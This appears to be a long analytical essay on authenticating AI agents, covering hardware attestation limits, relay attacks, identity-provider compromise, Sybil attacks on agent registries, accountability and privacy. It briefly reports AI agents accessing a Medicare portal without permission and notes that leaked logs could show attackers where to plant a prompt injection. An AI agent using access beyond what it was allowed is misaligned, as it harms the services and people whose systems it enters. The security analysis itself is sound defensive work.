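Intel and AMD both say that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms the researchers targeted and leaves Intel's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* both rule out mitigations for the same reason. Schemes built on these chips have the same limit. *PAL\*M*, for example, does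 not claim security against devices on the memory bus or swapped GPUs.

### When the operator is the party being checked

The vendors' position makes sense if the attacker is an outsider. To attack the release agent's VM in an AWS data centre, an outsider has to get past guards, open the right server and leave a device inside without anyone noticing. AWS staff could do it more easily, but AWS has little to gain from forging one library's release and a great deal to lose.

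Now suppose the library's company keeps the server in its own office, and the registry accepts releases only from builds that an outside reviewer has approved. The company has made changes that it doesn't want reviewed. Because it owns the machine, it can open the case and spend months on the attack without anyone outside the company seeing or stopping it. It could even buy a second machine, extract that machine's key, and leave the office server untouched.

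Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. An operator with a soldering iron can undo that separation. For example, BuilderNet, an Ethereum service, uses TDX so that its users don't have to trust the operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could still extract secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection.

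So the weight the registry gives a report should depend on who could have tampered with the machine. The report is good evidence that outsiders and the host's ordinary software did not, provided the firmware is sound, but weak evidence that an operator with physical access and something to gain did not.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

In *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008), Parno described a related problem, which he called a *cuckoo attack*. A person wants to check the computer in front of them, but malware on it forwards their challenge to a second computer that the attacker owns. The second computer's TPM returns a genuine report of clean software. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't expose the attack, because it confirms that the TPM is real but not which computer contains it. One remedy Parno considered was printing a fingerprint of the TPM's key on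 the computer's case.

The registry is remote, so it can't read a label on the machine. Putting the agent's public key into the attestation report stops simple forwarding, but only while the private key stays inside the VM. An attacker can rent or buy a machine, start the approved build on it and get a genuine report. If they then extract the private key with a physical attack, they can use that report for a malicious agent elsewhere.

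Similar problems affect *attested TLS*, which ties a hardware report to an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, finding that an attacker could divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks. The flaw affected real systems, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

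Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that the danger is narrower. If the other machine runs the same approved software and nobody can physically attack it, being diverted there does little harm. Where the attestation report covers the server's certificate, a relay works only if a private key leaks. But he assumes that keys leak only through physical attacks, and an ordinary bug in the agent's software could also leak one.

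Several proposals would tell a verifier whose machine produced a report:

- *AMD's VLEK* replaces the chip's own signing key with one that AMD issues for a particular cloud company. It works only on AMD chips, and AMD designed it for cloud companies.
- *Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements* let an owner sign a machine's unique identifier, but cover only Intel's technologies.
- *TEE Anchor* applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm. The verifier compares the chip's identifier in the hardware report with the one in the owner's certificate. In Sakurai's tests, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. He tested the Arm version only in an emulator.
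- *Data Center Execution Assurance*, from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), links the report to a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's part, and points out that a TPM brings weaknesses of its own.
- *The Proof of Cloud Alliance* keeps a shared public list of chips and their locations. Members may have to visit a machine before adding it, and additions need a majority vote.
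- *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a GPU and its network location from timing measurements, without special hardware.

With owner-signed identifiers, an attacker can't use a key extracted from their own chip to impersonate an AWS machine, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that chip. But someone who extracted a Milan chip's seed before selling the server could forge reports under the new owner's name. Sakurai leaves supply-chain attacks out of scope and expects owners to reset machines where they can.

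All of these proposals rely on somebody to vouch for where the machine is. This works well if AWS vouches for a machine it rents to the library's company. If the company vouches for a server in its own office, the registry learns only that the company under suspicion has the machine. The registry would then need to have an outside body inspect the site or require an independent host.

### A compromised identity provider

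The identity provider can undermine all of this with one false signature. It might make a mistake, such as approving a registration entry so broad that the documentation agent also qualifies as `release-agent`. Or an attacker might take over its systems or steal its signing key. Ganesan's threat model excludes a compromised identity provider, as is common in such designs, but identity providers have been compromised before.

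DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted to identify websites. The security firm Fox-IT investigated its collapse in *Black Tulip* (2012). The main events, all in 2011, were:

- *17 June:* An intruder entered DigiNotar's network.
- *10 July:* The intruder issued a false certificate covering Google's websites.
- *19 July:* DigiNotar detected the intrusion. It revoked the false certificates it found but told neither the public nor the browser makers.
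- *28 August:* A Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's sites.
- *29 August:* DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate, and browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities.
- *3 September:* The Dutch government took control of DigiNotar's operations.
- *20 September:* DigiNotar was declared bankrupt.

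The false Google certificate was usable for 50 days, 41 of them after DigiNotar knew about the intrusion, and about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had probably encountered it. Investigators counted at least 531 false certificates, which the intruder issued through DigiNotar's own systems. As with the malware on the laptop, a signing key can sign something false without leaving its owner's hardware.

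DigiNotar couldn't be sure it had found every false certificate, so revoking them one by one wasn't enough. Browser makers had to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates, and its honest customers, including Dutch government services, had to replace theirs. A registry that relied on one identity provider for thousands of libraries would face the same choice if that provider were compromised: accept possible forgeries or block every honest agent that used it. Supporting a second provider would make it easier to drop the first.

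Chrome could protect Google because it already had a list of the authorities to expect. The registry could do the same by letting the library's company name its provider in its account settings, then rejecting certificates for `release-agent` from any other provider. Public logs help with false certificates from the named provider. Many browsers now require website certificates to appear in such logs, where the real owner of a name can look for certificates it didn't request. An identity provider for agents could publish a similar log, but it would also reveal which companies use agents and when.

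### Short lifetimes and revocation lists

If only the agent's credential is stolen, the provider can limit the damage in two ways. It can issue credentials that expire quickly, or it can publish a list of credentials that services should no longer accept. The longest a thief can use a stolen credential is roughly:

- with a revocation list: time to notice + time to publish the list + time until the registry downloads it
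- with a short-lived credential: the time left before it expires

Suppose a thief copies the release agent's certificate and private key at 09:00, just after the certificate is issued, and the company notices at 16:00. The company publishes its revocation list at midnight each day, and the registry downloads the list every six hours.

| Arrangement | Thief's access ends | If nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
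| One-year certificate with the revocation list | By 06:00 the next day, after 21 hours | After a year |
| One-year certificate with a live check before each release | At 16:00, after 7 hours | After a year |
| One-hour certificate, no revocation | By 10:00, after 1 hour | After 1 hour |
| One-hour certificate, and malware that keeps obtaining new ones until the company removes it at 16:00 | By 17:00, after 8 hours | When someone removes the malware |

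The main advantage of a short lifetime is that it works even if nobody notices the theft. It protects much less if the attacker can obtain replacements, and hardly at all if the attacker controls the provider, since they can issue themselves another certificate. A notice through Shared Signals could shorten the waits in the first and last rows, but the company would still have to notice the theft first.

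Credentials that can't change every hour, such as the keys built into chips, still need revocation. Sakurai notes that a compromised machine normally has to be reported to the chip maker, which may take some time to revoke the machine's key. An owner that signs its own machines' identifiers can withdraw its endorsement immediately. In his tests, checking the owner's revocation list added less than a millisecond.

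### When the provider is unreachable

Short certificate lifetimes make agents depend on the provider being available. If the release agent's machine renews each certificate halfway through its lifetime, a one-hour certificate has between 30 and 60 minutes left when an outage begins. In a four-hour outage, the agent would be without a valid certificate for at least three hours. An eight-hour certificate would last through the outage, but a thief could use it for up to eight hours.

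A registry that checks each credential's status live needs a rule for when the provider doesn't respond. If the registry allows the request, an attacker with a revoked certificate may be able to publish just by blocking the status check or overloading the provider. Web browsers have had this weakness for years, because many accept a certificate when they can't reach the service that reports its status. If the registry refuses the request, an attacker who overloads the provider can stop every company that uses it from publishing.

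The better choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *q* be the probability that a request during an outage is malicious, *H* the harm from accepting a malicious release and *C* the cost of delaying an honest one. Refusing is better when:

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

With invented values of $1 million for *H* and $500 for *C*, the registry should refuse if more than about one request in 2,000 is malicious. It shouldn't estimate *q* from ordinary days, because an attacker may have caused the outage.

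The registry should therefore normally refuse public releases during an outage, since most can wait a few hours. It can let the agent keep using the test area if the agent recently passed a check. An urgent security fix is a harder case, because *C* could be as large as *H* if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The registry could let two people from the company approve such a release with passkeys they registered in advance, which don't depend on the provider. An attacker might try to cause an outage to use this route, so the registry should notify all the library's maintainers whenever someone uses it.

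## Can a service tell who stands behind many agents, and hold them to account?

Suppose the hardware, the keys and the identity provider all work as intended, and a thousand agents apply to publish on the package registry, each with its own key. Every signature is valid, but one person may have generated all thousand keys in a few seconds, and the signatures would not show it.

This matters because many of the registry's rules apply to each identity separately. If each new agent may publish five packages a day, an attacker who registers a thousand names can publish 5,000. If the registry bans one name for a malicious release, the attacker has 999 left. One actor posing as many independent parties is called a *Sybil attack*. Giving every running instance its own identifier doesn't prevent this, since an honest company may also run hundreds of instances.

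### What Douceur proved

The standard result on these attacks is from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*. He considered a network whose members know each other only through messages, and where no central authority verifies identities. An honest member presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present many. He also assumed that messages always arrive and that members can use public-key cryptography. Both assumptions favour the defender, which makes his negative result stronger.

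Without an authority, a member can test newcomers itself or rely on other members to vouch for them. A direct test has to demand something that one actor couldn't do alone, such as solving many hard puzzles within a minute. Douceur showed two problems with this:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can pass as ρ members. If a volunteer's old laptop has to be able to solve the puzzle, someone with 1,000 times its computing power can answer for 1,000 agents.
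- If the tests happen at different times, there is no limit at all, because the attacker can use the same computer for each test in turn.

Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs *q* members to vouch for it, *q* dishonest members can vouch for as many fakes as they like. If the honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can gain roughly (number of honest members)/*q* identities, which is 100 when there are 1,000 honest members and *q* is 10.

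To avoid these problems, members would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time, and each identity would need more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

The package registry could still stop Sybil attacks despite his result, because it can act as a central authority or appoint one. But his result doesn't explain how an authority should ensure that each party gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out this gap and adds that, in practice, an authority needs a manual or in-person process, which may be expensive and slow.

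Some later defences are based on who trusts whom. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) reviews several, including SybilGuard and SybilRank. They rely on the assumption that honest members are well connected to each other and have few links to fake ones, so trust that starts from known honest members rarely reaches a fake. Other researchers have shown that attacks at the edge of the network defeat some of these methods. Honest newcomers also start at the edge, with few links to anyone.

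### What cheap names cost newcomers

A registry that can't tell newcomers from returning attackers may distrust all newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates the loss from this distrust, using a repeated game in which players meet at random. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1.

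Full cooperation is stable when names are permanent, because players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer each round and earn a payoff of 2 every time.

One remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players exploit them at first. Every newcomer, including an honest one, then loses 1 in the first round. Someone who keeps cheating and changing names averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 per round, less than the 1 available from staying honest. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with a small rate of mistakes or malice, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than this one.

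The package registry could impose dues by limiting every new agent to the test area for a month. In the game, each player uses one name at a time, but an attacker with a thousand free names can put them all through the month at once, at almost no cost. Prost similarly concludes that rate limits work only if identities have a cost.

Friedman and Resnick also considered charging an entry fee, which lets the registry trust newcomers immediately but shuts out people who would gain too little to justify paying it. Their other suggestion was a certificate that each person can get only once per community and that is not linked to their real name. Ford and Strauss proposed enforcing the limit of one per person through "pseudonym parties", in-person events where each attendee receives one online persona. They argue that accountability usually fails because people can throw identities away, not because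 the identities are anonymous.

### One identity per device

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a system, AIRS, that requires hardware to enrol an AI agent. Competing companies, called *registrars*, enrol the agents, and one central operator records which devices have been used. The proposal is an individual submission to the IETF, which has not endorsed it. Drake works at 1id.com, which the draft lists among its implementations.

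The strongest guarantee covers agents enrolled with a physical TPM or a security token such as a YubiKey. For a TPM, enrolment works roughly like this:

1. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for a key built into the TPM.
2. It encrypts a random secret that only that TPM can recover. The TPM's replies then prove that the agent's signing key was created inside the same chip.
3. The registrar hashes the built-in key to get a fingerprint of the device.
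4. The central operator checks that no other identity has used the fingerprint, then issues a permanent identifier.

A device can never back a second identity, even after the first one closes. An agent may add a backup device, but that device can then never back another identity either.

An attacker's hardware cost is then:

cost per identity = device price / identities allowed per device

The prices in this table are invented.

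| Hardware | Price | Identities | Cost per identity | Treatment in AIRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security token | $50 | 1 | $50 | "Portable" tier, one identity per token |
| Physical server with a TPM, rented for an hour | $2 | 1 | $2 | "Sovereign" tier, if the registrar can verify the TPM |
| Server that creates virtual TPMs | $5,000 | 1,000 | $5 | "Virtual" tier, with no claim that identities are scarce |
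| The same server, used for longer | $5,000 | 1,000,000 | Half a cent | The same |
| Key held in software | $0 | Any number | $0 | "Declared" tier, with no hardware claim |

Renting hardware is cheap for a short attack but doesn't suit a lasting one. Whoever holds the device can sign with its key, so the attacker loses control when the rental ends. At $2 an hour, 25 hours of rental costs as much as a token. The attacker also needs a different physical machine for each identity, because AIRS reserves each machine permanently. Without that rule, one rented machine could pass the test repeatedly, which is the weakness described in Douceur's second result.

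A server's owner can create a virtual TPM, enrol it, delete it and create another, so Drake does not claim Sybil resistance against whoever runs the server. The package registry would have to decide which tiers to accept.

Software keys cost nothing to create, so registrars and the central operator hold attackers back by limiting new enrolments. In the May 2026 revision, Drake suggested starting with a limit of 20 enrolments per internet address per hour. At that rate, an attacker could enrol a thousand agents from one address in 50 hours, or from 100 addresses in half an hour.

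### Keeping the count at one

The May revision made a stronger claim about hardware, stating that creating *N* identities requires *N* devices, which would make large-scale fraud "economically infeasible". But it let any organisation with an internet domain run its own namespace, and one device could have an identity in each namespace. A $50 token enrolled in 20 namespaces would have supplied identities at $2.50 each, although a service could have detected this by comparing fingerprints.

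The October revision has a single namespace for real use. It also now counts only one specific key per TPM, because a TPM often carries certified keys of several types, and a registrar that accepted any of them could issue an identity for each. Drake limits the scarcity claim to physical TPMs and tokens, and even for those he doesn't promise that identities will exactly match devices. The design depends on making each new identity expensive and holding it accountable afterwards.

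These changes make AIRS more dependent on the central authority that Douceur's result calls for. Douceur observed that systems based on keys built into hardware implicitly rely on whoever certifies the keys. In AIRS, services rely on the chip makers, the central operator and every registrar. A dishonest registrar could invent fingerprints for devices that don't exist, and the central record would accept them as long as they were all different. Drake proposes auditing registrars and removing a dishonest one's accreditation, but this may happen only after the fake agents have done damage.

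### Devices aren't people

Even if every registrar is honest, AIRS counts devices. A company with 10,000 laptops may already own 10,000 usable TPMs, at no extra hardware cost, while a student with one laptop has only one. An attacker who has put malware on other people's computers might be able to enrol the TPMs in those computers too, which would prevent the owners from using them for their own agents.

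AIRS also doesn't record who owns the devices. An agent can enrol with no human operator. The May revision had an optional field for an operator's email address, but the October revision bars operators' contact details from the central record. Registrars and other services can keep this information separately. But if a thousand agents belong to the same company, the package registry can't find that out by looking them up in the central record.

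Honest users also bear this cost. The library's company runs its release agent in a confidential VM. If the agent's key is in that VM's virtual TPM, AIRS puts the agent in the same virtual tier as an attacker's thousand virtual machines. To reach a higher tier, the company would need a physical token or access to a physical machine's TPM. That is a small expense for a company but may be an obstacle for a volunteer who runs an agent on free cloud credits.

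If a device's previous owner enrolled it, a second-hand buyer can't use it for another identity in the top tiers. The same would apply to the next customer of a rented server.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, shows what can happen when agents are easy to register. The security firm Wiz found that the site's main database was open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. The site didn't limit the rate of registration, so anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program.

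The 17,000 figure counts registered owners, which may not equal the number of people. Okta's *Agents run amok* says the owners table contained Twitter details and the email addresses used to register agents, and one person can have several email addresses and Twitter accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that the exposed data included more than 35,000 email addresses in all. The average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show whether most owners had many agents or a few owners had hundreds of thousands.

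It is also unclear how many of the accounts were agents. People could post as "AI agents" by sending the site an ordinary web request, and Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote that the site couldn't tell an agent from a person with a script. AIRS wouldn't have solved this, because a person can enrol a device and write the messages themselves.

Requiring a different device for each identity would have raised the cost, though. At the invented price of $50 per device, 1.5 million identities would cost $75 million. Renting servers at $2 each would reduce this to $3 million, if 1.5 million different machines were available. Moltbook would probably have had far fewer agents, including fewer honest ones.

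### Which credential acted, and who has to answer

*Attribution* means establishing which credential was behind an action. *Accountability* means that some person or organisation can be made to answer for it. Suppose a malicious package appears on the registry. To get from attribution to accountability, an investigator has to establish several more things:

- The agent, and not a thief, used the credential.
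- A known operator ran the agent.
- The operator, the creator or somebody else was responsible for what went wrong.
- That party is within reach of a court, a contract or some other penalty.

Moltbook failed at the first of these. Its database also exposed the agents' access keys, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* quotes Nagli as saying that an attacker could have taken over any account, including well-known ones. So even a log that correctly identified the account behind a post could have implicated an innocent owner. The site has since fixed the flaw.

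Hardware-held keys make such theft harder, but as Drake notes, a hijacked agent can still sign with its own key.

A service can impose some accountability without learning anyone's name. If the package registry bans an AIRS identity, the attacker can't enrol the same device again, and loses any good reputation attached to the old identifier. The ban deters an attacker only if:

price of a new identity + dues + lost reputation > expected gain from the attack

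A $50 token might deter someone who posts spam for a few dollars, but it won't deter someone who expects to make $100,000 from a release that steals passwords. In that case the registry needs to link the agent to a legal identity, so that there is a person or company it can sue or report to the police.

A long-established library is in a better position because the company behind it has a valuable reputation to lose. Even so, a ban may punish the wrong party if an attacker hijacked the release agent. No AIRS operator can cancel an identity for bad behaviour. Drake leaves each service to decide whom to refuse, so a ban from one package registry has no effect elsewhere unless other services learn of it and agree with it.

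Who can impose a penalty also depends on where the agents operate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents and can stop any of them. In the second, several organisations have agreed on common rules. In the third, agents meet through public infrastructure that no central authority governs, and nobody is currently able to act on some of the risks. The package registry can enforce its terms of use against its own members, but it may be unable to penalise an attacker in another country.

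### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government in September. Requiring agents to present a signed identity to the portal would have had a different effect at each stage.

| Stage | What identification could have changed | What it couldn't have changed |
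|---|---|---|
| Access in June | The portal could have refused agents that had no permission | An agent can look like an ordinary web browser or use a person's account |
| June to August | The portal's logs could have named OpenAI, so the government could have contacted the company | Somebody still has to read the logs and see a problem |
| August to September | Matching identifiers could have helped both sides trace what the agents did | OpenAI still had to decide when to notify the government |

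Identification might therefore have shortened the delay by up to three months, but only if the agents had identified themselves and the portal had acted on that information. Identification alone wouldn't have blocked the agents. A portal that accepts all signed requests would still have let them in, though it would have kept a better record of their requests.

The last delay was about accountability. By August, OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so better attribution wasn't needed to identify the company. A legal deadline for reporting such incidents would have been more useful. The case is also fairly easy because the operator was a large, well-known company that came forward. An anonymous operator could have stayed silent, and the government might then have had only a credential or an internet address to investigate.

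### Agents that never enrol

All of this assumes that agents enrol, and an attacker's agent may have no reason to. If a website strictly limits identified agents and treats everyone else as a human visitor, agents benefit from hiding what they are. An identity scheme works better when enrolled agents get access that other visitors don't.

The package registry can do this because nobody can publish anonymously. It could refuse every agent without an approved identity and every publishing token that isn't tied to a key. But human maintainers still need to publish, so an unenrolled agent would try to use a maintainer's account. It might steal the password, buy the account or have the maintainer's permission. In each case the registry would record a valid human login and attribute what the agent publishes to the maintainer, whose account may have been stolen or deliberately lent.

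Checking for a human at sign-up gives only limited protection. Even if no AI system could pass the check, a person could pass it and then hand the account to an agent. Likewise, an agent can't attend a pseudonym party, but someone who did can let an agent use the persona they received. The one-per-person rule would still limit an attacker, who would need a thousand cooperative people to get a thousand accounts.

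For a public release, the registry can ask the maintainer for a fresh approval on their own device, as in Ganesan's design. A stolen password alone wouldn't pass that check. A maintainer who has willingly lent the account to an agent would approve the release anyway, but the registry would have a signed approval from someone it can hold responsible.

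## What do authenticated agents cost in privacy and open access?

A signed approval lets the registry identify whom to hold responsible. But an identifier that stays the same at every service also lets those services recognise the agent and combine their records of it. This poses little risk to the library's company, since its releases are public anyway. The risk is greater for a volunteer who uses one agent both to publish a hobby library and to manage their personal affairs.

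### One identifier, many records

Suppose the volunteer's agent shows the identifier 7F3A wherever it goes.

| Service | What it stores under 7F3A |
|---|---|
| Package registry | Releases of a library, with the volunteer's real name |
| Airline | Searches for flights on particular dates |
| Pharmacy | A monthly order for the same medicine |
| Job site | Applications to two of their employer's competitors |

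The job site may not know who the applicant is. But if it buys or steals the registry's records, it can look up 7F3A and find a name, and one named record is enough to identify all the others.

Chan and colleagues compare this to how cookies track people across websites. Unlike a cookie, which a person can delete, a hardware identifier can last as long as the chip. Drake's AIRS deliberately makes its identifiers permanent, and the attestation tokens in RFC 9711 can carry a device's serial number. The problem is smaller on a rented cloud machine, because the chip belongs to the host and serves many customers over time.

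An identifier can reveal who its user is even if no service has linked it to a name. Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details in an incident report may be enough to identify someone. The company running the agent may also keep a database that matches identifiers to user accounts, which a thief could copy or a government could demand. Chan and colleagues expect pressure to attach more information over time, and warn that services might use it to rank users. Honest people could then lose access because they have a trait that happens to correlate with fraud.

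Identifiers can also help attackers pick targets. An attacker might learn from a leaked log which agents publish popular packages or move large sums of money, and which websites each agent reads before it acts. If an agent that releases software always consults one small documentation site, the attacker knows where to plant a prompt injection. Advertisers and political campaigns could use the same information to steer an agent's recommendations to its user.

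### What the issuer can see

An identity provider may learn even more than the services do, depending on how often they consult it.

| Arrangement | What the provider learns |
|---|---|
| An hourly certificate that works at any service | The agent is running |
| A separate token for each service | Every service the agent plans to contact |
| A live check by the service on each request | The service and time of every request |
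| A revocation list that services download | Nothing about individual requests |

If the volunteer's agent makes 200 requests a day and every service checks its status live, the provider receives 73,000 records a year. With hourly certificates, it receives at most 8,760 renewal requests a year, none of which includes a destination. But live checks are the fastest way to stop a stolen credential, so avoiding them to protect privacy can slow revocation.

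The agent can partly avoid this by fetching a signed statement from the provider that its credential is still good, valid for a few minutes, and passing it to the service. The provider learns that the agent asked, but not which service it was going to. Some websites already do this for their own certificates. A thief could still use a stolen credential until the last statement expires.

The authenticator that Ganesan proposes keeps a similar record on the user's side. Each time it signs or refuses a request, it logs the agent, the mandate, the action, the target and the outcome. This log would be very useful after a bad release, but it also records everything the agent did with a credential, and on a work laptop the employer might read it.

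State identity systems for people already show two privacy problems. Estonia's identity card gives each service a certificate containing the holder's name and national personal code, so every service receives the same number. China's national network identity service, in force since July 2025, lets people prove their identity to an online platform without giving it their name, but the state runs the service and could see which platforms request proof. A mandate built on either system would probably have that system's weakness.

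### Separate keys and hidden claims

The simplest remedy is a different key for each service. Ganesan includes this in his design, so the registry and the airline would see unrelated keys. He does this for security, though, and other parts of the design could undo the privacy benefit. The mandate also names the authenticator, whose key lasts for the life of the device. If that name is the same in every mandate, two services can use it to link their records. An email address, payment card or home internet address would also link them.

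*Selective disclosure* limits what a credential reveals. In one common method, the issuer gives each claim a random number, or salt, and signs a list of hashes:

hash = H(salt || claim)

The agent reveals only the claims a service needs, along with their salts, and the service recomputes their hashes. The salts prevent the service from uncovering a hidden name by hashing every likely one. The volunteer could show the registry that their agent runs an approved build without revealing their country or employer.

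Chan and colleagues suggest that only government authorities should see a user's legal identity. Deciding who should see a system prompt is harder, since it may contain private details as well as signs that someone has tampered with the agent. They also note that it is difficult to stop recipients from passing information on.

The method has other limits. The issuer's signature and the list of hashes look the same each time, so they can act as an identifier themselves. The agent can avoid this by using each credential once, or by using a signature scheme that produces a fresh proof every time. Harmless claims can also identify someone in combination. Suppose 10,000 agents use the registry, 5% run a certain build, 2% come from a certain country and 10% have a certain insurer. If these traits are independent, the number of agents with all three is:

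10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 1

And a service can simply refuse any agent that won't reveal everything.

### Proving that a chip is genuine without naming it

Early TPMs also had a privacy problem. To avoid showing its permanent key to every service, a chip could get temporary keys certified by an outside authority, but that authority could link them all to the chip. In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (DAA), which removed the need for an authority that could link the keys. The TPM standard adopted it.

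In simplified form, it works like this:

1. *Joining.* The chip proves to an issuer, often its manufacturer, that it is genuine. It then chooses a secret number *f*, which the issuer signs without seeing. The issuer learns which chip has joined, but not *f*.
2. *Challenge.* The registry sends a nonce and a number *B*, its base, which anyone can derive from the registry's name.
3. *Signing.* The chip computes a pseudonym, *N* = *B*^*f* mod *p*, where *p* is a large public prime. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the issuer's signature on the same *f*. The proof covers the nonce and the data that the chip is attesting.
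4. *Checking.* The registry checks the proof using the issuer's public key.

The registry learns that a genuine chip approved by this issuer signed the data after the challenge. If it has seen *N* before, it also learns that the same chip has returned. It can't work out the chip's serial number, the value of *f* or the pseudonym the chip uses elsewhere, even if the issuer hands over its joining records.

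With *p* = 23, two chips would look like this:

| Chip's secret *f* | Pseudonym at the registry (*B* = 3) | Pseudonym at the airline (*B* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 12 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |

With numbers this small, anyone could find *f* by trying every value. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to find *f* or to tell that 13 and 12 come from the same chip.

This offers a less intrusive way to limit how many accounts one device can open, because the registry could allow one account per pseudonym without a permanent identifier like the one in AIRS. A chip can also use a random base each time, which prevents the registry from recognising it.

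DAA hides the chip's identity but not the measurements it reports. If the volunteer's laptop has an unusual combination of software, those measurements may identify it almost as well as a serial number would. DAA also helps little with the publishing step, because the registry has to identify which library's owner is making the request.

### Banning a device nobody can name

Anonymity makes it harder to shut out one bad device. If an attacker extracts *f* from a chip and *f* becomes public, each service can compute *B*^*f* from its own base *B* and reject any request with that pseudonym.

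More often, the secret is still inside the chip. Suppose the chip with *f* = 5 belongs to someone who publishes malware. The registry can ban pseudonym 13, but the airline sees the same chip as pseudonym 12 and can't connect the two. The issuer can't help, because it never saw *f*. If the chip used a new random base for each request, even the registry couldn't block the next one.

Intel's EPID, a later scheme based on DAA, addresses this by having services share a list of signatures from misbehaving devices and requiring every chip to prove that it produced none of them. Each entry requires a separate proof, so a list of 1,000 entries adds 1,000 proofs every time an honest chip signs something. Someone also has to decide what goes on the list, and a device's owner may find it hard to contest an entry when no one can tell whose device it refers to. The remaining option is to reject every chip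 in the group, including the honest ones.

### Who gets shut out

Better privacy technology doesn't help an agent that can't get a credential in the first place. Suppose the registry accepts only reviewed builds on secure hardware, with certificates from five approved issuers. Each condition has a sensible purpose, and each excludes somebody:

- A volunteer who fixes one line of an open-source agent changes its hash. The fixed version needs a new review, which somebody has to pay for.
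- An independent developer may have no relationship with any of the five issuers.
- A machine without a TPM or other dedicated secure hardware can't reach Ganesan's level AL2. A server with an AMD Milan chip would fail too, if the registry stopped trusting those chips after the seed extraction.

Chan and colleagues worry that if services begin to require IDs, people who run their own agents may have to use a company's agent instead, unless they can get an ID easily. They suggest something like Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues website certificates automatically. That would work well for names, because software can check who controls a domain or a key. It would do much less for the volunteer's modified agent, because no automatic check can establish that a build is safe.

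They recommend that services keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with lower rate limits. Even so, they think such agents could be badly disadvantaged if most agents prefer to deal with others that have IDs. IDs might then become effectively mandatory, even without a formal requirement.

### Two earlier fights

People had this argument about personal computers in the early 2000s, when an industry group and Microsoft promoted "trusted computing". Critics such as Richard Stallman and the security researcher Ross Anderson objected that it would take control of a computer away from its owner. In a 2003 analysis, the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepted that the hardware could improve security, but warned that services could use attestation to require a particular company's software and lock out its competitors.

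The foundation proposed an "owner override", which would let a computer's owner choose to send a report that didn't match the software running on it. Websites could then no longer force people to use an approved browser. But the override would also let a dishonest operator pass off an altered release agent as the approved build, so the registry's case for attestation depends on owners not having this override.

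The critics were partly right. Google now offers Android developers a similar attestation check, and some banking apps refuse to run on phones whose owners have replaced the operating system, but attestation did not become a condition of using the web on a PC.

In 2023, Google engineers proposed *Web Environment Integrity*, which would have let websites request an attestation through the browser. This was a statement about the user's device and software, signed by a party such as the maker of the operating system. Its aims included detecting bots, fake advertising views and cheating in games. Mozilla and others opposed the proposal, arguing that sites would turn away unusual browsers and operating systems. Google dropped it that November in favour of a narrower tool for media embedded in Android apps.

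The engineers had considered a safeguard called a *holdback*, in which browsers would withhold the statement from a small, random share of visits. A site that refused every visitor without a statement would then lose some ordinary visitors too, so it would have a reason to keep another way in. A holdback might suit a news site estimating how many of its readers are bots, but not a registry guarding public releases, because an attacker could claim that the browser had withheld the statement.

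### Signed agents and lists of approved ones

The current dispute is about agents that browse and buy on a person's behalf. Web Bot Auth lets an agent's provider sign the agent's requests. Anyone can create a key, so the system excludes nobody by itself, but a site can exclude agents by choosing which keys to accept. Many sites leave much of that choice to the company that filters their traffic. Cloudflare, one of the largest such companies, keeps a directory of verified bots and signed agents that its customers can use to decide which ones to let in.

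Critics see agent authentication as a new form of gatekeeping. People don't need an airline's permission to use a particular browser, and an agent that follows its user's instructions can seem much like a browser. A large AI company can negotiate with an airline or with Cloudflare, but a volunteer with a modified agent would have trouble getting a reply from either.

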